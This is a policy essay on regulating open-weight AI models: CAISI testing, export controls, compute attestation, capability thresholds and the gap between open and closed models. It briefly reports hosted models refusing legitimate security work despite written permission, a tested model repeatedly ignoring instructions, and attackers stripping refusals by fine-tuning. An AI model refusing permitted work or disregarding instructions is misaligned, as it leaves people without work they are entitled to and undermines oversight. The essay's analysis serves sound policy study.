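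CAISI nearly didn't publish some of these findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's executive order. On June 30, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter calling for CAISI to resume publication.

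Publication resumed on July 17, when CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment it had finished nine days earlier. The Kimi K3 results followed within a week, and Fasano and colleagues cite the GLM-5.3 assessment from September. No one seems to have publicly announced that the instruction was lifted, but it clearly no longer stopped reports on Chinese models.

It may still have applied to others. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, yet the publications that NIST, its parent agency, lists for the following months include no assessment of an American model. In a letter of August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports, and criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. (The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or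 CAISSI. Its NIST page still lists assessing foreign systems among its tasks.)

### What a test can do after release

CAISI reported on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.AI published the weights, too late to keep the model from anyone determined to misuse it.

The report could still help defenders decide how urgently to act and help companies understand what they would be running. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超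 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute's finding supports what Z.AI had said about its model.

Testers can also test the same weights again a year later with better tools, to see whether the model has become more dangerous in practice. The results for one model give a government some warning about the developer's next one.

A staged release gives regulators a better chance to act before the weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). CAISI and AISI released their results on July 23, four days before anyone could download the model. But neither had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights, so the early warning helped only defenders.

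### Where export controls could apply

Export controls are one of the few legal tools the US government has already used on a model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can work even after developers lose control of their weights, but only at chokepoints where a government can still block something.

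The clearest point of control is before publication, while an American developer holds every copy. The government could require a licence to release the weights of any model above a capability threshold. The Biden administration wrote a narrower rule in January 2025, which covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it, according to a LessWrong post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

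After a model's weights are published, the government can still control physical chips and access to computing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says American controls have already expanded to cover remote cloud services. The government could also act against a foreign developer through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms. The department has weighed using the list against Chinese AI companies. It added Z.AI in January 2025, but anyone could still download the company's GLM-5.3 from an American website. To stop those downloads, the government would need a rule that applies to the website.

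One weakness of export controls is the lack of a standard for using them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June directive against Anthropic revealed enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for exercising it. A published capability threshold would supply part of such a framework.

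Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. These might include short deadlines, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

The broader objection is that controls don't work when people can get similar abilities elsewhere. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, says this made the restrictions on Anthropic's models hard to sustain, and that officials lifted them after the company agreed to extra safeguards. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The Lawfare article on OpenRouter suggests that chip controls may even have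 sped up China's progress. That is hard to establish, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with all the chips they wanted. A delay of a few months may still be worth having for safety if defenders use the time.

### Overseeing computers instead of files

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes leaving weights widely available and overseeing the machines that run and retrain them. He argues that restricting access pushes people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services, where governments see even less.

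The main mechanism is attestation. A chip contains a secret key that its owner can't read. When someone starts a job, the chip records which software is running and signs the record with the key, so an inspector can check it. Chips could limit large jobs that lack a valid record and report whether they are still in an approved country. The US Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify chips' locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Santana Gomes would add an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

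Computing power is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. The paper cites estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. An agreement between the two could therefore cover about 90 percent of the total. Without China's cooperation, an American scheme would not cover Chinese developers' own machines.

The proposal is weakest on the problem that motivates it. Santana Gomes criticises the EU for missing modifications that take little compute, but a cap on large jobs would miss them too. Logging every job would catch them in principle, but would considerably reduce privacy. Even then, the log might record that somebody fine-tuned a model for three hours, but not whether they taught it Portuguese or removed its refusals.

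The paper acknowledges that existing hardware is another difficulty. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had these features, an eighth of the stock would still lack them after three years. The paper cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, and just three of the smaller type would give an attacker enough memory to run a compressed copy of GLM-5.3.

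Overseeing infrastructure would therefore do more against large operations than small ones. A gang running thousands of attacks at once needs a lot of computing and may have to rent it from a cloud company, which might notice. Such oversight would miss someone running one altered model on a few old chips, so guarding against that person depends on testing the model before its weights are published.

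## The arguments for one standard, a stricter line for open models, and an exemption

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government has to decide how strictly to treat an open model before its release. The American AI industry divided over this question in July 2026, after the Chinese open model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, eventually signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models and denied trying to protect Anthropic's closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

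The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei writes in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. They disagree about open models that do have such capabilities. A government could treat these models exactly like closed ones, give them the same test but different duties, set a lower capability threshold for them, or exempt them.

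### Equal treatment from test to duties

Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later made testing and auditing one of five principles for AI legislation. MacCarthy would extend equal treatment to the duties that follow testing, requiring every developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes its model.

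The best case for one standard starts from the fact that a town that loses its electricity suffers just as much whether the attackers rented a model or downloaded one. The law should therefore limit the harm and let developers choose how to prevent it. Equal treatment gives companies no reason to publish a model, or to keep it closed, just to avoid a rule. A single standard may also be easier to defend in court. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), regulators generally care about capability, foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm, so a capability test is easier to justify than a rule about openness.

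Amodei adds that people should test whether open models are more dangerous rather than decide in advance. He thinks new training methods might make open models safer.

A single standard can't treat open and closed models equally in every respect. If the law sets the same limit on harm for both, an open model will usually have to be less capable to meet it, because it has fewer protections against criminal use. Allowing both the same capability means accepting more harm from the open model. MacCarthy's wording, an acceptable level of risk, implies the same limit on harm, so his standard would block some open models that it would allow if they were closed.

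### One test, then different duties

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open models and wants the United States to develop more of them. But he expects them to need different safety rules, because users can modify the weights and developers can't recall them. A government could combine such rules with a common threshold and test. Every model would then be judged by the same standard, but the developer's duties would depend on what it can still control.

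This position is appealing because every duty would achieve something. The government wouldn't order Meta to monitor other people's computers, but would still require monitoring for closed models even though open developers can't do it. Crossing the line would only mark a model as needing attention and wouldn't automatically prevent its publication.

But a law that excuses open developers from a duty has to replace it with another. Suppose a company spends $30 million a year on filters, monitoring and investigators for a hosted model. If publishing the weights ends the duty to provide these safeguards without creating another, the company can save that money by making the model easier to misuse. The law could instead require a longer staged release, or proof that the refusals are hard to remove. Someone would then have to judge whether these measures protect people as well as monitoring does,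 which again requires a limit on harm.

### The case for a lower line

Tse and colleagues make the fullest case for a lower line. They judge the danger of a release on four dimensions: deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience.

The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what conditions. A host can apply the same settings and monitoring to every customer, but anyone can put an open model into a medical system or a private project, under any country's laws. Misuse of an open model is therefore less likely to be blocked.

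Threat sources are the people and accidents that might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. A host can choose which of these people may use a model, but publishing the model makes it available to all of them.

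Enabling capability is what a model can contribute to a particular harm, measured for an open model in the worst case.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher, for instance, when companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. A release crosses the line when the other three dimensions together create more danger than society can absorb. Resilience can count in favour of publishing an open model, because defenders can adapt it to their own needs. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time if the models' users become good at finding threats.

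Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had taken a similar view in a 2023 online discussion. He wanted different capability benchmarks for open and closed models because he worried much more about some risks, such as biological misuse, when the weights were public. One objection was that developers should perhaps assume someone will steal their weights, and so hold closed models to the same standard as open ones.

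Neither Hubinger nor Tse and colleagues say how much lower the line should be. An example with invented numbers illustrates the scale. The expected number of successful misuses in a year is the number of people who try to misuse the model, times the share the safeguards don't block, times the chance that someone who gets through succeeds.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack, and the government tolerates 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. If a closed model's safeguards block 99 percent of these people, ten get through, and the government can accept a model that gives each of them a 1 percent chance of success, since 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If an open model's refusals block only the 10 percent who can't get around them, 900 get through, and the highest acceptable chance is about 0.011 percent, some 90 times lower.

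A factor of 90 is a large difference in ability. It equals about 780 points on the scale CAISI uses to compare models, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If real attacks followed the same scale and the line for closed models were at GPT-5.5's score of 1,260, the line for open models would be at about 480. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800, would be far over it. Real attacks probably don't follow the scale exactly, but a lower line could affect many more models than people might expect from the word "lower".

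### How the result depends on closed safeguards

The factor of 90 depends mostly on the assumption that the closed model's safeguards block 99 percent of misusers. The table below, which also uses invented numbers, shows what happens if the safeguards block fewer misusers or if someone steals the weights.

| Model | Share of misusers not blocked | Highest acceptable chance of success | Compared with the open model |
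|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 0.011% | |
| Closed, safeguards work | 1% | 1% | 90 times higher |
| Closed, safeguards block only 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 9 times higher |
| Closed, safeguards fail completely on 60 days a year | 17% | 0.058% | 5 times higher |
| Closed, with a 5% chance that a thief publishes the weights at the start of the year | 5.5% | 0.18% | 17 times higher |

If a regulator approved the closed model on the assumption that each attempt at misuse had a 1 percent chance of success, but its safeguards failed on 60 days a year, the expected number of successful misuses would be about 1.7 a year instead of 0.1. The example therefore supports a higher line for closed models only if their developers can show that the safeguards work reliably and the weights stay secure. A closed model with poor safeguards should have a line not much higher than an open model's.

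The calculation also treats all misusers as equally skilled. People who can get past a host's filters and account checks are probably better attackers than average. If they are five times as likely to succeed, the factor of 90 falls to 18.

A lower line for open models can make sense even after a worst-case test. The test already counts the ability an attacker could add, but it doesn't measure how many people can use that ability. In the example, 900 people can use the open model and ten can use the closed one.

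A government could allow for this difference without setting two capability thresholds. It could use one threshold to decide which models need scrutiny, and then compare each model's remaining risk with the same limit on harm. Open models would face a stricter decision about release, but a developer that found a durable way to block misuse would get credit for it. A fixed lower line would give that developer no credit. (It would be simpler to apply, though, because nobody would have to estimate how many misusers a safeguard blocks.)

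### What a release adds

All of these figures assume that misusers have no other model. If an open model that gives them a 1 percent chance of success is already public, 900 people can use it, and the expected number of successes is nine a year. Publishing a second, equally capable model adds almost nothing to that number, because the same 900 people could already use the first. A rule against the second release would inconvenience its developer and protect hardly anyone.

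Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put the argument from marginal risk at the centre of the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked analysts to first describe a threat and the defences against it as they would be without open models, then estimate how much risk open models add. Tse and colleagues accept this approach but note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what people can already use.

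NTIA applied the same test in its 2024 report to the US government. It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out ever restricting them. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

People who want to exempt open models can cite the first finding, but NTIA's recommendations don't support an exemption from testing. The agency wanted the government to define which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the results where possible. The evidence has also changed since 2024, when no model could take over a simulated company network. By July 2026, an open model had done it.

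The main weakness of a marginal standard is that small additions accumulate. In the example, a new model that raises the chance of success from 1 to 1.1 percent is only a tenth better than the one already available, but it adds 0.9 successes a year, nine times the total the government was willing to tolerate.

A fixed baseline, such as the models available at the end of 2026, would prevent this. But it might stop a developer from publishing a model only slightly better than ones people can already download, which would do little for safety and look unfair. A yearly budget for added risk would also limit the total, but it would reward whoever published first.

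The moving baseline therefore correctly measures the effect of one release, but measuring the effect of a policy requires the fixed one. A regulator could use marginal risk to decide how urgently to test a model, and compare total risk with the fixed baseline every year. If total risk were rising too fast, the regulator could tighten the rule for all developers' future models.

### The case for an exemption

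The August framework is the clearest example of an exemption, although officials have said they expect to end it. That month Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, argued against a fixed regime at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said regulation would stifle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours of finishing any official process, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news report. Burak Oktenli similarly objects that users will alter a published model faster than the government can test it.

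A good case for an exemption combines three points. There is little evidence that open models cause additional serious harm, their benefits are large and already visible, and developers abroad may publish similar models whatever one country does. If all three are true, a restriction would certainly sacrifice some of those benefits and might not prevent much harm.

That is a better argument against restricting models than against testing them. A test before release may take a few weeks, and the government can still let the developer publish afterwards. Testing would also help supply the missing evidence. NTIA warned in 2024 that prohibiting open releases would prevent the government from learning about them, but exempting them from tests has much the same effect.

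Cairncross's warning about speed is a good reason not to write a particular hacking exercise into a statute. But an agency could update its tests without new legislation, as AISI did when models began to solve all its puzzles. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. Requiring a test without penalizing a high score would let them act early while imposing a fairly small burden.

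Some "safe harbour" proposals would still require models to be tested. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) would protect leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

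### What the benefits of openness justify

The signatories of the July letter argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that publishing weights lets many more people look for flaws. Tse and colleagues agree that some research into how models work requires access to the weights. A developer could provide some of this benefit by giving weights only to vetted researchers, but it would have to know in advance who was likely to find something.

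Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. But according to Mishcon de Reya, Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models whose safeguards limited the work they needed to do. The firm says hosted models regularly refuse legitimate security work, even when the tester has written permission, and that some of this work can be done reliably only with an open model.

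Amodei doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories' example comes from cybersecurity, where a software maker can send out a fix within days. Both may be right about their own field, in which case a government should be stricter with open models in biology than in hacking.

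Competition from open models is a more ordinary benefit, but it affects far more people. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1 the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. In August, DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in weekly requests on OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks. (Mozilla promotes open software and signed the July letter.) A business that runs its own copy of an open model doesn't depend on one supplier, and customers who never use open models still benefit because closed developers have to compete with their prices.

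Open models also give many countries a way to avoid depending on foreign companies. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Santana Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A country without those chips can't train its own leading model, but it can adapt a small open one. He also argues that restrictions push activity out of sight, citing a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is only weak support because it concerns workplace rules rather than dangerous models.

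Most of these benefits don't require a model that can hack a power company. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model on their phones. A high capability threshold wouldn't apply to such models, but a much lower one might apply to general models, because the skills that make a model good at programming also make it better at hacking.

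The benefits of open models are a strong argument against a ban, a fairly strong one against a very low threshold, and a weak one against testing the few open models that reach a high threshold. Cyber defence is the main exception, because defenders may need the same ability that the threshold is meant to catch. Staged access could give defenders that ability before attackers can download the weights.

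### Who can afford the test

Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's plan defensible but points out that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, which would be 19 percent of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year and about 0.02 percent for a company that spends $10 billion. Waiting for a result also hurts a start-up more if it has only one product.

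Critics suspect that big companies want rules only they can follow. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but adds that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone. The exemption also has to depend on the model rather than the company's size, because a small team can start from a powerful open model and make it more dangerous.

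Both sides can be suspected of self-interest, since Nvidia has as much at stake as Anthropic. But OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, even though their main AI products are closed models, so what a company sells doesn't fully explain its position. Asking who would set the threshold and who would pay for the tests makes more sense than asking about motives.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. According to 观察者网, companies would have a large say in safety reviews. This would bring in technical knowledge that the government lacks. But if the biggest developers held most of the seats, they could choose tests that suited their own models, so small developers and people who build on open models would need seats too.

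The government could also pay for the tests. If five open models a year came near the threshold, a laboratory trial for each would cost about $9.5 million in total. Hedlin wants the government to go much further and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open models that meet its criteria for performance and safety. This would give developers a financial reason to make open models safe, but the government would be judging the safety of a product it was also buying.

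### Whether closed models give enough warning

If open models always reach a dangerous ability some months after closed ones, a government could test only closed models and use the results as a warning. NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway". Restrictions on open models work best before an ability appears in one of them, so the runway is the time officials have to act.

Most estimates put the best open models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months on its index of general capability. By May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Mozilla estimated a gap of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can finish. By that estimate, when the best closed model can finish tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open model can finish tasks that take about seven.

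Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so the longer gap could be more accurate. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a gap at the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

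A government that relies on the gap should plan for a short one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew to 93 days only because another month passed. At the repair rate assumed earlier, about 23 percent of vulnerable machines would still be exposed after 64 days, compared with 2 percent after 177 days. In biology, even six months would be too short to develop and distribute most defences, and METR's author proposes only one laboratory trial in that time.

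Officials could get more warning by testing closed models earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models before releasing anything. If the government tests a closed model a month before its release, a 64-day gap would give officials about 94 days of warning.

An average gap between open and closed models can also hide an open model's strength in one field. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 ranked first in a public ranking for building website interfaces but was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 in expert office work, so graders would probably prefer Fable 5 about 63 percent of the time. A developer that trains an open model specifically for hacking, as Z.AI did, could catch up in that field while staying months behind in others.

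The gap may not last, either. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, after which closed models would no longer provide any warning. The projection is rough, and a later estimate of 3.6 months for the best models suggests that closed models have sped up too.

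Testing closed models first is therefore a good way to decide when open models need testing, but it can't show what a particular open model will be able to do. If open models remain six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, one could match OpenAI's Astra in March or April 2027. For the warning to be useful, the American government would have to start testing open models before then.
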